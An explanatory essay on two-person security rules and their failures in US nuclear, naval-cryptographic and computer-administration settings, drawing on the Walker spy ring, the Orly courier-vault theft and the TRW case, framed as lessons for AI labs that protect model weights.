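# How two-person rules have failed in military and intelligence settings, and what that predicts for AI labs

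## What is a two-person rule, and what does it assume?

A two-person rule is a security rule under which no one may carry out a dangerous act, or have access to a dangerous or secret object, without a second authorized person who could notice a wrong move. Armed forces apply it to nuclear weapons and to the keys that set cipher machines. Organizations with sensitive computer systems apply a software version to their administrators, and some AI companies now apply it to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The rule is also called the two-man rule, two-person concept, two-person control, or dual authorization, but the name doesn't reliably indicate how strict the rule is.

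NIST's *two-person control*, a glossary entry from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the US government's formal definition as "continuous surveillance and control of material at all times" by at least two authorized people. Each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorized procedure in the task and must know the security requirements, so a witness who signs a form without understanding what he watched does not qualify. NIST's *no-lone zone (NLZ)* defines the companion term for places as an area where, whenever anyone is inside, at least two cleared people must be within sight of each other. The rule allows the zone to be empty, so locks, seals and alarms have to guard it between visits.

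### Two people at a nuclear weapon

The nuclear form goes by the name two-person concept. For the department that builds the warheads the point is access: the US Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* is a way of working in which no lone individual has unrestricted access to a nuclear explosive. The military version concerns acts as well. Under the US Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), an instruction for every Air Force unit that operated, maintained, guarded or moved nuclear weapons, the aim was that one person alone could not perform an incorrect or unauthorized act on a weapon, a weapon system or a critical component. (The missile rules of 2023 cite a different instruction on tampering, so this wording is best taken as that of its date.)

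Each member of a team had to be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program, which screens and monitors people who work around nuclear weapons, and have completed training in "surety", the military's word for safety, security and control together. Members also had to know the job's surety requirements, be designated to perform the job, and be able to detect a wrong act promptly. Anyone who detected one had to take immediate steps to stop it.

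The Air Force required a violation to be reported whenever a lone person in a no-lone zone had the chance to tamper, even if that person touched nothing. A momentary gap did not count if nobody could have done harm during it. On a team of three or more, one member could step out of sight into a lavatory if it gave no access to the weapon and the others knew where that member was.

Missile launch systems also enforce the rule mechanically. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an account from a missile wing's public affairs office, describes the sequence for the Minuteman III, the land-based US intercontinental missile. A crew of two officers in a launch control center first enables the missile with a code, a step that one of the wing's code controllers compares to cocking a pistol. The officers must then turn a key and three cooperative switches simultaneously to send what crews call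 a launch vote. According to President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*, an entry in an online reference work, the two keys are too far apart for one person to reach both in the short interval allowed. An officer who overpowered a colleague and took the second key therefore still could not turn both in time.

A launch also takes two votes from two separate crews, and the code controller whom Wiese quotes concludes that one crew cannot launch by itself. But the US Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) suggest that a lone vote could take effect. They set a timer of at least 30 minutes on a single vote so that other control centers have time to notice and inhibit it, and the timer would have little purpose if a lone vote could never lead to a launch. They also normally require that at least two control centers in a squadron be able to monitor and inhibit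 each missile. The safeguard against a rogue crew therefore seems to depend on other crews' watchfulness as well as on the two-vote requirement.

### Two combinations on one safe

Keying material is the lists, cards or electronic keys that set a cipher machine for a given day. It needs a different mechanism because it spends most of its time in storage. According to *Two-Person Integrity*, a Navy training text for radio operators, it gets the highest protection of anything in a cipher system. The US communications-security version of the two-person rule, two-person integrity (TPI), is meant to keep anyone from reaching this material alone.

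The Navy tightened its key handling after the Walker spy ring came to light in 1985, and the US Navy's *Electronic Key Management System (EKMS) Policy and Procedures* (2017) sets out a mature form of the system. A Top Secret key is under two-person integrity (TPI) from the moment it arrives until someone destroys it or passes it on. Whenever the key is out of its container, two authorized people must keep each other and the key in constant view. They then lock it in a vault or safe that opens only with two different combinations, "A" and "B". The custodian, who receives, stores and issues the unit's keys, may know one combination, and an alternate may know the other. No one may know both or change both, and after a change each holder tests only his or her own. US Army Europe used colors to make the same division. Each two-person safe had a check sheet with a red side and a blue side, and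 each team initialed its own side.

The safe can't protect a key once it is loaded into a working cipher machine. Where someone could extract a Top Secret key from the equipment, the Navy accepts any of several substitutes for the safe: two people who stay in sight of each other and the machine, a metal cage with two locks, two locks on the door of the room, bars over the racks, or a camera whose screen allows a constant view.

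These requirements apply only to Top Secret keys. A Secret key needs no second person unless a local command requires one. *Security Checks*, another Navy training text, describes a looser rule with nearly the same name for Top Secret documents. That rule does not apply when one person is briefly alone during normal duty hours. It neither requires both people to have equal access nor creates a no-lone zone.

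### A second approval for administrators

System administrators are privileged users, meaning their accounts can read, copy or change what ordinary users cannot. Because no physical lock separates them from the data, software enforces the two-person rule through multi-party authorization. When an administrator asks to export a database or widen someone's access, for example, the system holds the command until another authorized person has reviewed and approved the request. It should record both names. If several people share an account, the system can't tell whether two approvals came from two people.

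NIST's catalogue of security controls includes a version of the two-person rule for US government systems. The text, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Dual Authorization*, lets each organization decide which privileged commands need two approvals, so a system can have the control and still let one person run an important command. A related control, in Tenable's *Dual Authorization*, requires two people's approval before anyone moves or deletes audit records, the logs investigators use to reconstruct what an administrator did. NIST also calls for different people to run access control and audit, as the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* sets out. NHIMG's industry glossary, a weaker source, treats the approval path as part of what needs protecting. An administrator who can edit the list of approvers can add a second account and approve his own request.

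The software form is weaker than the nuclear one in one respect. Two people at a warhead watch the work from start to finish, whereas a software approver usually sees a description of the act at one moment, and the requester then proceeds alone. The approver's ability to detect a wrong act therefore depends on how much detail the request includes.

### Insiders, mistakes and coercion

A two-person rule addresses several threats at once, and a pair of people well suited to one may be badly suited to another. According to *Separation of Duties*, a guideline from the Missouri Office of Administration, dividing roles means that a malicious user would have to collude with at least one other person, and a second operator can be expected to catch many of the first one's mistakes. Two old colleagues who know the job well may be the best pair for catching mistakes but the worst for preventing theft.

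A blackmailer who coerces one custodian gets only one combination, but an armed intruder can threaten two people in the same room. A second person somewhere else, such as the crew in another launch center, is more useful against an intruder. The US Air Force missile rules let one officer of a crew sleep on duty, but generally not while an outsider is in the center. The exception is for a few senior commanders, and only if they have had no access to studies of unauthorized launch and do not know the current unlock values.

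Requiring a second person also has a drawback, because either person can block a legitimate act. According to Wiese, the missile force deals with this in two ways. Several centers together can override one that tries to inhibit an authorized launch, and the reliability program screens for people who might refuse to turn their keys on a valid order as well as for people who might turn them without one. For computer systems, NIST tells organizations to consider the risk of dual authorization where public or environmental safety may need an immediate response.

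### The assumptions

A rule on paper can demand a second person. Whether that person adds protection depends on seven conditions.

1. The second person is present, with a view of the work. Even the Air Force's strict version let team members lose sight of each other briefly where constant observation was unsafe or physically impossible. That is sensible, and it is also a gap that can widen into habit.

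2. The second person is competent. In 2013 an unqualified visitor, such as a specialist called in for a repair, could enter a no-lone zone only with a complete two-person team as escort, and the US Air Force did not let two people with only interim certification form a team.

3. The second person is attentive. Both missile officers must be awake when, for example, the container that holds the authenticators is unlocked, the blast door is unsecured, or all the seals on a critical component are in doubt. At other times one may sleep. For part of a shift, then, the protection comes from locked containers and numbered seals, with a single officer awake beside them.

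4. The two are independent. The guards who control entry to a no-lone zone could not count as partners for the people inside it. For computer approvals, NIST suggests rotating the duty so that the same two people do not have time to form an understanding. Independence has a second meaning that screening for disloyalty does not reach: one cause, such as fatigue or a shortcut that the whole unit has learned, can disable both people at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

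5. Every route to the asset falls under the rule. Pairs of officers inspect the seals on launch panels, code equipment and diagnostic access points at each change of crew, because a second key protects little if a maintenance port gives the same access. A seal does not stop anyone. It tells the next pair that someone has been there. For data the routes multiply, since a backup or an old server may hold the same files under weaker control.

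6. No one holds both halves. The missile rules forbid any individual, code courier team or installation team to have at one time a combination of codes that reveals what it takes to enable or launch a weapon. Knowledge can be a half as well. Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), people with a special category of Energy Department access called Sigma 14 may not serve on a two-person team that could give access to a nuclear weapon. In the US Navy key system, if one person learns both combinations outside an emergency, the unit must change both, count its keys and report an incident.

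7. The rule stays on under pressure. Nearly every version allows a waiver, a suspension of the rule that someone authorizes or tolerates. The Air Force allowed deviations when an emergency immediately threatened people or the security of a weapon, and specified that war plan exercises were not emergencies. The Navy exempts tactical units from TPI during field exercises and operations, and exempts admirals' communicators deployed away from their headquarters. It still wants at least two people present when a commander orders a safe opened in an emergency.

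### What a second person does not stop

Two people can defeat the rule by colluding, which is one reason no US service relies on it alone. US Air Force doctrine combines the two-person concept with reliability screening and permissive action links, which are locks that prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon before entering an authorized code.

Misuse by people acting within their authority is harder to detect, because the second person checks whether an act follows procedure, and these acts do. An administrator who requests access that the job routinely requires will probably get approval, whatever he or she means to do with the data, and an analyst can memorize a file in full view of a colleague.

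The rule also does not stop a valid order from the top. Both officers in a launch center must authenticate an execution order before they act on it, but they confirm only that it is genuine, not that it is wise. The 2024 US Department of Defense instruction names the President as the sole authority for the use of US nuclear weapons, so the rule binds everyone who handles a weapon but not the person who can order its use.

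## How did the Walker ring steal Navy cipher keys, and what changed afterwards?

John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, began selling cipher settings to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s, and the ring he built kept delivering Navy secrets until the FBI arrested him in May 1985. In the aftermath of his arrest, the Navy introduced the two-combination safes that now hold its Top Secret keys. Before then, it had at least one two-person rule, which covered the destruction of secret papers, but the evidence suggests that one trusted man could store keys and use them daily on his own. Popular accounts tend to blur which two-person rules the Navy had at the time.

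### Walker's posts and what he copied

Walker enlisted in 1955 and rose from radioman to warrant officer, serving in the radio room of a nuclear missile submarine along the way (*The Navy's Biggest Betrayal*, Naval History Magazine, 2010). He received a Top Secret cryptographic clearance and passed the Personnel Reliability Program, the screening required for members of two-person nuclear teams. By 1967 he was a watch officer at the Atlantic Fleet submarine force's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia. He was also short of money, partly because of a bar he had opened in South Carolina.

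That October he photocopied a document at work, pocketed the copy, and the next day drove to Washington and walked into the Soviet embassy. The document listed the following month's settings for the KL-47, an old rotor cipher machine. It came from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications. Its format matched NSA papers that another spy had supplied, which persuaded the KGB's station chief, Boris Solomatin, that the offer was genuine. Walker left with a few thousand dollars.

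Sources differ on when Walker began selling to the KGB, but October 1967 has the best support because people on both sides of the transaction agree on it. The magazine uses that date, citing Walker, Solomatin and Oleg Kalugin, the KGB officer who first managed the case. *United States of America v. Jerry Alfred Whitworth* (1988), a federal appeals court ruling from the Ninth Circuit in a case against Walker's partner, puts the start in 1968. *Ultra and the Walker Case* (Smith, 1997), a Navy captain's comparison of the case with the Allied breaking of German ciphers, dates the sales from "at least 1967".

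The court divides a cipher system into its "logic", the fixed mathematical procedure, and its keying material, which changes every day. An eavesdropper needs both, so a key list was valuable to anyone who had the machine. The Soviet Union probably acquired one by luck, after North Korea captured the American spy ship Pueblo in January 1968 with a KW-7, a cipher machine for teletype circuits, and its manuals on board. Moscow then lacked only the daily settings, and Walker had delivered a KW-7 key list earlier that month. Replacing the equipment would have been slow, since the Crypto Museum estimates that production of the KW-7 reached 38,000 units.

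Walker's method needed little skill. His armed forces courier status let him carry documents from headquarters to his room in the officers' quarters, where he photographed them with a miniature camera from the KGB. He could deliver only a small amount of film. The KGB wanted just two dead drops a year, at hiding places where he left material for collection, and at first everything had to fit inside one soda can. He estimated that copying just 20 of the hundreds of messages that crossed his desk in a watch would have taken more than 100 rolls over six months. Keys suited these limits well because one day's setting could decrypt all of that day's recorded traffic on a circuit.

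It is less clear how current the keys were. Walker maintained that he mostly supplied expired lists, which the Navy guarded much less carefully, and that his handlers advised him to avoid future ones. According to the magazine, probably few commentators accept his version, and his first delivery was a list for the coming month. Still, it is plausible that most of the lists he sold had expired. An expired key can't decrypt later messages, but it can decrypt any message recorded while it was in force. The Navy allowed 72 hours to destroy a key after it expired, and during that time the cards had no further use on board but kept most of their value to a foreign service that had recorded the traffic. Smith accepts that many messages were probably months old by the time the Soviets read them, and thinks the more lasting harm came from what the Soviet navy learned about American technology and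 doctrine.

Walker's later posts made spying harder but did not stop him. On training duty in San Diego, he had to get material from a classified library past several checkpoints of Marine guards. He also forged papers showing that his security clearance had been renewed. While serving on the supply ship Niagara Falls, he had to fly from Vietnam to the United States for one delivery in 1972. He returned to a Norfolk headquarters in 1974 and retired from the Navy two years later.

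### Whitworth's posts

By then Walker had a replacement, Jerry Whitworth, another Navy radioman. They had met in 1970 in San Diego, where Walker was chief instructor at a school for radiomen. Walker testified that in September 1974 he told Whitworth he had been selling classified material at a profit. (Smith puts the recruitment in 1971, but the court's account is more detailed and rests on testimony.) He told Whitworth that the buyers were allied countries, such as Israel, or private publishers of defense information. Whitworth, who had left the Navy three months before, agreed to rejoin and steal classified material for half the proceeds.

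The Ninth Circuit set out his postings, deliveries and pay in enough detail to tabulate.

| Post | Position | Deliveries to Walker | Payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diego Garcia, 1975–76 | Supervisor of the technical control facility | 1 | $4,000 in advance, $18,000 on delivery |
| USS Constellation, 1976–78 | Supervisor of cipher equipment and material | 7 | $76,000 |
| USS Niagara Falls, 1978–79 | Chief radioman and custodian | 4 | $24,000 at the time |
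| Alameda Naval Air Station, 1979–82 | Head of the telecommunications center for most of the period | 6 | $210,000, of which $100,000 was for the Niagara Falls material |
| USS Enterprise, 1982–83 | Radioman | 1, partly out of focus and redone in 1984 | None |

The payments to Whitworth total $332,000, and the largest was for his year as a custodian. On the Niagara Falls, he held keys used on several ships. Walker had held the same post a few years earlier, according to the magazine.

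Whitworth found it harder to photograph documents unobserved at Alameda, so Walker bought a van, and the KGB paid $10,000 for it. Whitworth parked it near his work and photographed keying material inside. The court and magazine accounts don't include the reason Alameda was harder, which may have been a stricter rule or just a busier room. Either way, Whitworth could still take keys out to a parking lot and bring them back, which he could not have done if a second person had kept them in constant view.

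Walker recruited the ring's other two members, his son Michael and his brother Arthur, but neither took part in the key thefts. Michael, a clerk on the aircraft carrier Nimitz, copied more than 1,500 documents. Arthur, a retired officer at a defense contractor, supplied ship repair records and damage-control manuals.

### Discovery and sentences

Walker's former wife, Barbara, exposed the ring. She had found a grocery bag of classified documents within a year of his first visit to the embassy, and he had twice taken her along to a drop. In November 1984, with her daughter Laura's encouragement, she told the FBI. The agent who interviewed her noted that she drank a large glass of vodka as they talked, suspected that she was telling the story out of ill feeling toward her ex-husband, and marked the report as not worth following up. The report stayed in a Boston file until a supervisor, on a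 routine quarterly check of inactive cases, sent it to Norfolk.

The Norfolk office tapped Walker's phones. On 19 May 1985 agents followed him through rural Maryland, where he left a package of 127 classified documents from the Nimitz, and they arrested him at a motel early the next morning.

The FBI had missed an earlier chance to expose the ring. In May 1984 Whitworth wrote anonymously to its San Francisco office, signing himself "RUS", and offered to help break up an espionage system in return for immunity. The FBI answered through classified advertisements in the *Los Angeles Times*. He sent four letters, refused a meeting, and gave up the idea in August. The KGB had foreseen the danger that each additional member might talk. It had warned Walker from the start to tell his family nothing, and at a 1977 meeting in Casablanca his Soviet contact denounced him for bringing in a new agent.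 Two people who knew the secret eventually approached the FBI.

Nothing in the Navy's own handling of keys had raised an alarm in the meantime. Smith writes that Rich Haver, an experienced naval intelligence analyst, noticed from the early 1970s that the Soviets knew things they should not have known. Soviet intelligence ships kept turning up at the right place and time to watch American exercises. Investigators of such incidents usually blamed careless talk or predictable logistics. Smith suspects institutional bias at the NSA, which would have had to question its own systems. He adds that the cost of changing the Navy's ciphers worldwide made people reluctant to believe the change was necessary.

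John and Michael Walker pleaded guilty. John received a life term. Michael received 25 years and served until February 2000. A court convicted Arthur Walker after a trial in August 1985 and gave him three life terms and a $250,000 fine. Whitworth also went to trial, where John Walker was the government's main witness. In August 1986 the judge sentenced Whitworth to 365 years in prison, with no parole for 60 years, and fined him $410,000. Two years later the Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction and prison sentence, though it found that two of his tax fines exceeded the legal limit.

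### Which two-person rules existed before 1985?

In June 1985, while the Navy was still working out what it had lost, Navy Secretary John Lehman announced new precautions. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *US assesses and reacts to Soviet spy damage*, they included strictly enforcing an existing rule that two people be present when secret documents are destroyed. Units had probably been lax about the rule, since a service doesn't normally announce that it will strictly enforce a rule its units already follow.

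The evidence that a wider two-person rule covered storage and use at the time is weak. In November 1985 a Pentagon security commission recommended that the department establish a general policy against working alone near Top Secret material, which implies that no such policy existed, though there could still have been a special rule for keys. But a retired Navy cryptologist who signs himself Boyd recalls, in a reader's comment under a blog post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2005), that two-person control of cryptographic material came in after Walker's arrest. The comment is unverified and would be thin evidence alone, but it fits the way the thefts worked. Walker took papers to his bedroom and Whitworth took them to a van, and in the Ninth Circuit's narrative of Whitworth's posts nobody else holds half of a combination or has to be present when he opens a safe.

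Smith argues that the NSA's procedures would have adequately protected cipher equipment and keys if everyone had followed them, and that in Walker's case people obviously hadn't. He doesn't list the procedures, so we can't tell from his argument whether any of them required a second key-holder. His argument is stronger on personnel checks, because Walker had to forge his own reinvestigation, and a proper one might have caught him.

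The ring copied keys in the long stretch between their arrival and their destruction, when one man's access seems to have been enough, so for the most part it did not defeat a two-person rule. A two-person rule did cover destruction, but the thieves had no need to break it. A witness who watched Walker burn an expired card could truthfully sign the record of its destruction, even though Walker had already copied the card.

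### Why the inventories balanced

The same weakness ran through the whole system of accounts. A custodian keeps keys much as a storekeeper keeps stock, and at any moment an inspector can check a simple sum:

received = on hand + passed on + destroyed

Key inventories were designed to reveal missing keys, so they could not detect copying. Suppose a ship receives 30 daily keys for April. After ten days, the custodian has destroyed ten and has 20 in the safe. If he photographed all 30, including the ten before he burned them, an inspector would still find every key accounted for. Inventories do protect against the real threat of someone keeping the original, and a thief needs a camera and some privacy to get around them, but Walker and Whitworth had both.

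In a master's thesis at the Army's Command and General Staff College, US Army major Laura Heath asked why the system that carried operational orders to ships at sea was so defenseless against one sailor. She concluded that its design made it effectively impossible to detect or prevent theft by an insider, and that its audits were "incapable, even in theory", of detecting illicit copying. She also found that background investigations were cursory and often late, that far too many people had access to the keys, and that many organizations shared responsibility for security, with gaps between them. The blog post *masters thesis analysis of spy case* (2005) dates the thesis to June 2005. Schneier (2009), in *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System*, reprints her abstract but mistakenly calls the work a 2001 doctoral thesis.

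In the comments on Schneier's 2005 post, several former Navy radiomen object that she describes the KW-7 as the machine that protected the fleet broadcast. They say the KW-37 protected the broadcast, which ran one way from shore stations to ships, while the KW-7 served two-way teletype circuits. They seem to be right. A Navy text, *fleet broadcast 1978* (1978), lists the KWR-37, the shipboard receiver of that family, and the KG-14 as the cipher equipment in a typical multichannel broadcast system. One commenter said the mistake made him doubt the depth of her research in general.

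Her conclusion about audits still holds despite the error, because both machines used a daily key that somebody had to store, issue and destroy, and the ring sold keys for both. The error matters more for estimates of which messages the Soviets could read, because those depend on which machine protected which circuit.

Heath's and Smith's views are also partly compatible. Walker might have been removed from his job if the rules had been followed better. But once a cleared custodian had decided to copy keys, even a perfect inventory would not have caught him, though a person standing next to him might have.

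### What the Navy and the Pentagon changed

The first measures were quick and broad. Lehman said that nearly 900,000 of the roughly one million people in the Department of the Navy held security clearances, and he planned to cut that number by 10 percent soon and eventually by half. Commanders were to check the reliability of the people who controlled the flow of secret documents, and naval installations would begin random briefcase searches.

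In August 1985 the Navy started replacing its custodians. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that by January 1986 it had reassigned about half of the roughly 1,250 custodians before their tours would normally have ended. The Navy declined to give a figure, so the 50 percent estimate came from an officer who asked not to be named. The Navy called the reassignments a precaution that should not reflect badly on anyone. Replacing a custodian ends any private arrangement the old one had made and brings in someone who may notice oddities. But it is a weak defense against a spy like Whitworth, who changed posts four times and resumed copying at each new one.

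The fuller review was *Keeping the Nation's Secrets* (1985), the report of the Commission to Review DOD Security Policy and Practices, usually called the Stilwell Commission after its chairman, the retired general Richard Stilwell. The Secretary of Defense set up the commission in June 1985, a few weeks after the arrests, and its members included the director of the NSA. It heard 34 witnesses and made 63 unanimous recommendations in November. Because prosecutions were still pending, it did not tie any recommendation to a particular defendant.

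It found that the department had no special eligibility criteria for people who handled cryptographic material, and that it formally monitored trustworthiness and stability only in people with access to nuclear weapons. It proposed a "crypto-access" program for everyone with continuing access to cryptographic information in large quantities or for highly sensitive uses, and a reliability program, modeled loosely on the nuclear one, for people in other critical posts. Walker's record suggests that such a reliability program would have limits, since he had passed the nuclear screening years before he became a spy. In its *HPSCI Report* (1987), the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence described several recent cases that followed the same pattern, in which employees met the standards when hired, later decided to spy, and never faced a routine reinvestigation.

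The commission thought a polygraph test limited to questions about espionage was the only investigative tool that might have prevented the recent cases or caught them earlier. The House committee, however, thought the intelligence agencies relied too much on polygraphs, and pointed out that foreign spies had passed the CIA's polygraph tests.

The proposal closest to a two-person rule was the Stilwell Commission's advice that employees should not work alone in areas where Top Secret or specially restricted material is used or stored. The commission's proposal let the heads of the services and agencies prescribe waivers. The advice covered far more material than cipher keys but asked for less protection, since a colleague busy with other work at another desk would satisfy it. The Navy's looser rule for Top Secret documents is closer to this advice than to the strict rules for keys.

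The government went further for keys, deciding in 1988 to emphasize two-person control. Boyd recalls that most safes for cryptographic material became, in effect, a safe within a safe. One group of staff had the combination to the outer lock, and the other group had the combination to the inner one. The two-person integrity (TPI) rules in the Navy's 2017 manual are a later version of this arrangement, with an added requirement of constant view.

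That requirement directly counters the Walker method. Under it, Whitworth would have known only one combination on the Niagara Falls, and a partner would have had to be there whenever a Top Secret key was out of the safe. To photograph the key, he would have needed the partner's help or a lapse in the partner's attention, and to repeat the theft four times in a year, he would have needed one or the other each time. (A later section considers how likely a partner is to notice at least once.) A lone custodian could still copy most Secret keys, which the rule normally doesn't cover. The ring had also shown that a spy could recruit a friend in the same line of work. Walker and Whitworth never had to act as a pair, but two such men assigned to the same safe could have opened it together.

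### The price of a second custodian

Boyd calls the new arrangement "a scheduling nightmare". If a unit had four people qualified to handle keys and any two could open the safe, it could still work with the other two on leave. With split combinations, two people know the outer combination and two know the inner. Of the six possible pairs of absentees, two would leave the unit unable to reach its own keys, because both absentees know the same combination. Telling somebody the other combination would destroy the protection, so the unit has to train more people, which puts more people near the keys, or change the combinations each time nobody is available to open one of the locks.

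The burden grows when units are on the move. Marines in the Gulf War of 1990–91 worked under the Navy's system. *The Communications Security Material System*, a Marine Corps University paper, argues that differences in policies, procedures and attitudes over the handling of keys caused many problems for the Marines and fewer for the Army. The paper calls for a more usable and flexible Navy and Marine Corps program. Its argument covers the whole key-handling system, so it can't be read as a judgment on two-person integrity alone.

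Some of that flexibility now exists in the 2017 manual, which exempts tactical units and deployed admirals' communicators. The exemptions are reasonable for people who may be living in field conditions, but they make the rule weakest where units are most mobile and least closely supervised. Walker and Whitworth spent part of their careers on ships far from home.

There seems to be no published count of how often units have broken the rule since 1985. According to *Operations Billet Specialty*, a Navy training text for officers, an official called the controlling authority manages the keys for a given network and evaluates security incidents that involve them, while the unit's immediate superior oversees its handling of keys in general. But these officials depend on somebody noticing an incident. If two custodians have stopped watching each other, or have shared their combinations to save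 time, their record will stay clean until one of them reports it. The House committee worried about a similar decay in 1987, when it doubted that the political will behind the security reforms would last "once the glare of public scrutiny" had moved on.

### Fewer keys to copy

The other reform reduced how often anyone, alone or with others, handled a readable key. In over-the-air rekeying, a station encrypts the next key and sends it over a circuit protected by the current key, and the receiving machine loads it electronically. A radioman no longer has to take a new card from a safe each day and feed it into a slot, so he has much less key material to photograph or burn.

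The technology arrived gradually. The Crypto Museum dates the replacement of most KW-7s by the KG-84, a smaller machine that could take electronic keys, to 1988 onward, with some KW-7s in service until 1992. By 2003, *COMSCINST 2000.2*, a manual of the Military Sealift Command, which runs the Navy's supply shipping, had separate sections on over-the-air key distribution and two-person integrity. David Winters, a commenter on Schneier's post who claims a part in the change, says that over-the-air rekeying "smashed" the Walker type of threat by throwing out the old way of making, distributing and handling keys. He has an interest in the story, and the claim is too strong. A custodian can't copy a list that never reaches him, but a unit still needs an initial key before it can receive others by radio, and that key usually arrives in physical form. Somebody at the sending station also has access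 to keys for many units at once. A second person at the safe is still necessary, because when people handle fewer keys, each of those keys protects more.

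## How were guarded vaults at Orly, TRW and the Moscow embassy breached, or said to be?

The Walker ring mostly stole from places where one trusted man could reach the keys alone. Three other Cold War cases involved sites with guards, heavy locks and a short list of people allowed inside. Robert Lee Johnson, a US Army sergeant, robbed a courier vault in France while on duty alone. Christopher Boyce, a young clerk at a California defense contractor, copied cipher cards in a vault whose staff did not take security seriously. Two Marine guards at the US embassy in Moscow faced charges of working together to let Soviet agents in, but most of that accusation collapsed.

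### Orly: three locks and one guard

The US Armed Forces Courier Station at Orly Field, near Paris, handled secret mail between the United States and its forces in Europe. Johnson had worked for the KGB since 1953. According to *Two Cold War Spies Arrested (5 APR 1965)*, an article by Army staff historian Thompson, Johnson left the Army in 1956, re-enlisted early the next year, and moved to Orly in 1961 from an ordnance post at Orleans. At the KGB's request, he applied for a Top Secret clearance, and the Army granted it.

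Accounts differ on how far the KGB steered Johnson there. In Damn Interesting's *The Spy Who Loved Nothing*, a popular retelling, his wife's mental breakdown won him a compassionate transfer to Paris, a colleague suggested the guard job, and the KGB took a close interest only afterwards. Jushkin's *The man who handed hundreds of American secrets to the KGB*, an article on an Estonian news site, gives the Soviet side, in which the KGB's Paris office had already been watching the building and searched its own files for an agent who could get inside. That version flatters the KGB, but even in it Johnson hears of the opening by chance.

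Jushkin describes a concrete building with a single massive door and an American soldier outside. Inside, a steel door with two combination locks stood in front of a safe with its own complicated key. The Army could have given each combination to a different person, as the Navy later did with its cipher safes, but Jushkin says one official knew both combinations and carried the key. That official could open everything alone, and so could a thief who beat all three locks.

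Neither Thompson nor Jushkin mentions a written rule against being inside alone. If there was one, the weekend roster broke it. On days off there was no outside guard, and staff took turns guarding the building from inside, one at a time, around the clock. Most of them resented the duty. Johnson let his colleagues know that he was married and short of money, and they began paying him to take their shifts, presumably seeing it as an ordinary favor. If the roster had called for two guards, he would have had to buy out both of them or find a partner who would ignore what he was doing.

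Johnson copied the safe key, and the KGB supplied a portable X-ray device to find the one combination he could not get otherwise. Jushkin dates the first theft to the night of 15 December 1962 and says Johnson was on duty about twice a month until the end of April 1963, taking envelopes on almost every shift. A team at the Soviet embassy could process up to 30 envelopes a night, so Johnson probably took no more than about 300 in total.

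The timetable also required Johnson to leave the building twice, driving five minutes each way to hand over the envelopes and later twenty minutes each way to collect them. This left the center empty for about 50 minutes on each of those nights, and apparently nobody found out.

These details need some caution because Jushkin cites no sources and puts Johnson's transfer to the Pentagon in May 1964, whereas Thompson puts it in the fall. But the American record supports the outline of the story, including Johnson's posting, his clearance and the gravity of the loss. A Defense Department spokesperson later said that if war had come before the discovery, the damage "might very well have been fatal".

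The vault's controls played no part in that discovery. Johnson deserted in October 1964 and fled to Reno, Nevada. James Mintkenbaugh, a former soldier who had carried material for him, confessed to his brother, who urged him to go to the FBI. Johnson's wife also confessed. The CIA credited Yuri Nosenko, a KGB defector, with the identification that led to Johnson's trial. The US Attorney General announced the arrests of Johnson and Mintkenbaugh on 5 April 1965, almost two years after the last theft in Jushkin's account. A court later sentenced each man to at least 25 years.

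### TRW: a vault run as a private club

The best source on the TRW case is Boyce, who stole the documents. His formal statement to a Senate subcommittee, printed in a polygraph journal as *Senate Testimony* (1985), describes the "black vault" where staff at TRW, a CIA contractor in Redondo Beach, handled secret messages about intelligence satellites. TRW hired him in July 1974, at about $140 a week, through a friend of his father's. By December, aged 21, he had all his clearances and a job in the vault. From March 1975 to December 1976 he took or photographed documents, and his boyhood friend Daulton Lee sold them to the KGB in Mexico City.

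Boyce says only about eight people had authorized access and guards logged arrivals at the building. By his account, cipher cards came in sealed plastic envelopes. Staff were to open the envelopes only at the start of the month they would use the cards, and had to destroy used cards every day.

In his statement, he mentioned no two-person requirement for storing, using or destroying the cards. He set out to list TRW's lapses, and a broken two-person rule would have been among the most serious. He did recall a friend who was a bank teller telling him that her bank would never let employees open its vaults unsupervised. He also made eight recommendations, including bag searches, metal detectors, polygraph tests and an anonymous hotline, but did not recommend a second person in the vault. A rule may have existed on paper without a junior clerk hearing of it, but it seems likelier that TRW had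 none. That would fit the Stilwell Commission's proposal, later in 1985, of a rule against working alone.

The staff ignored the rules they did have. They threw used cipher cards toward canvas bags in a corner and mixed cocktails in the blender meant for destroying the cards. They kept rum behind the cipher machines and brought uncleared friends into the vault to drink. The project's security manager sometimes joined them. To keep their own supervisors out, they had a locksmith without a clearance shift the numbers on the vault's combination lock by half a click.

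Boyce could enter the building at any hour with a trivial excuse, such as a forgotten tennis racket. For a while he came in at 4 a.m. to process messages, locked up at 5:30 to go hunting with his hawk, and returned two hours later. The guards logged him but were not cleared to enter the vault, so they could not see what he did there. By restricting the vault to a few people for secrecy, TRW also kept out almost everyone who might have objected to what went on inside.

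A second person would have hindered some of Boyce's thefts more than others. He photographed documents inside the vault about six times, often after hours, when a rule against working alone would have been a real obstacle. But he also took documents out of the building more than a dozen times, sometimes in the satchel the staff used for liquor runs. His colleagues expected it to go out with orders and come back with bottles. A partner drawn from the same group could have watched him carry it to the door without suspicion, a common-cause failure arising from their shared habit.

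Boyce had reasons to stress TRW's negligence, since he was serving 68 years for espionage and for bank robberies he committed after escaping from prison. But his account is also unflattering to him, and TRW doesn't seem to have disputed its substance. TRW witnesses confirmed at the hearing that the company had tightened its security in recent years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boyce Begs Others to Avoid His Fate* (1985).

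In July 1984 Michael Tobias, a radioman on the Navy landing ship Peoria, hid cipher cards that he was supposed to shred. The rule required a second person for the destruction, but according to the Naval Investigative Service, a second radioman on the detail signed the destruction report for 12 cards without watching anyone destroy them. Unlike Walker, Tobias kept the originals, so a witness who watched the shredding would have stopped him. The theft was discovered because Tobias and a friend telephoned the Secret Service and offered to sell the cards back. Investigators recovered nine cards but never found two others.

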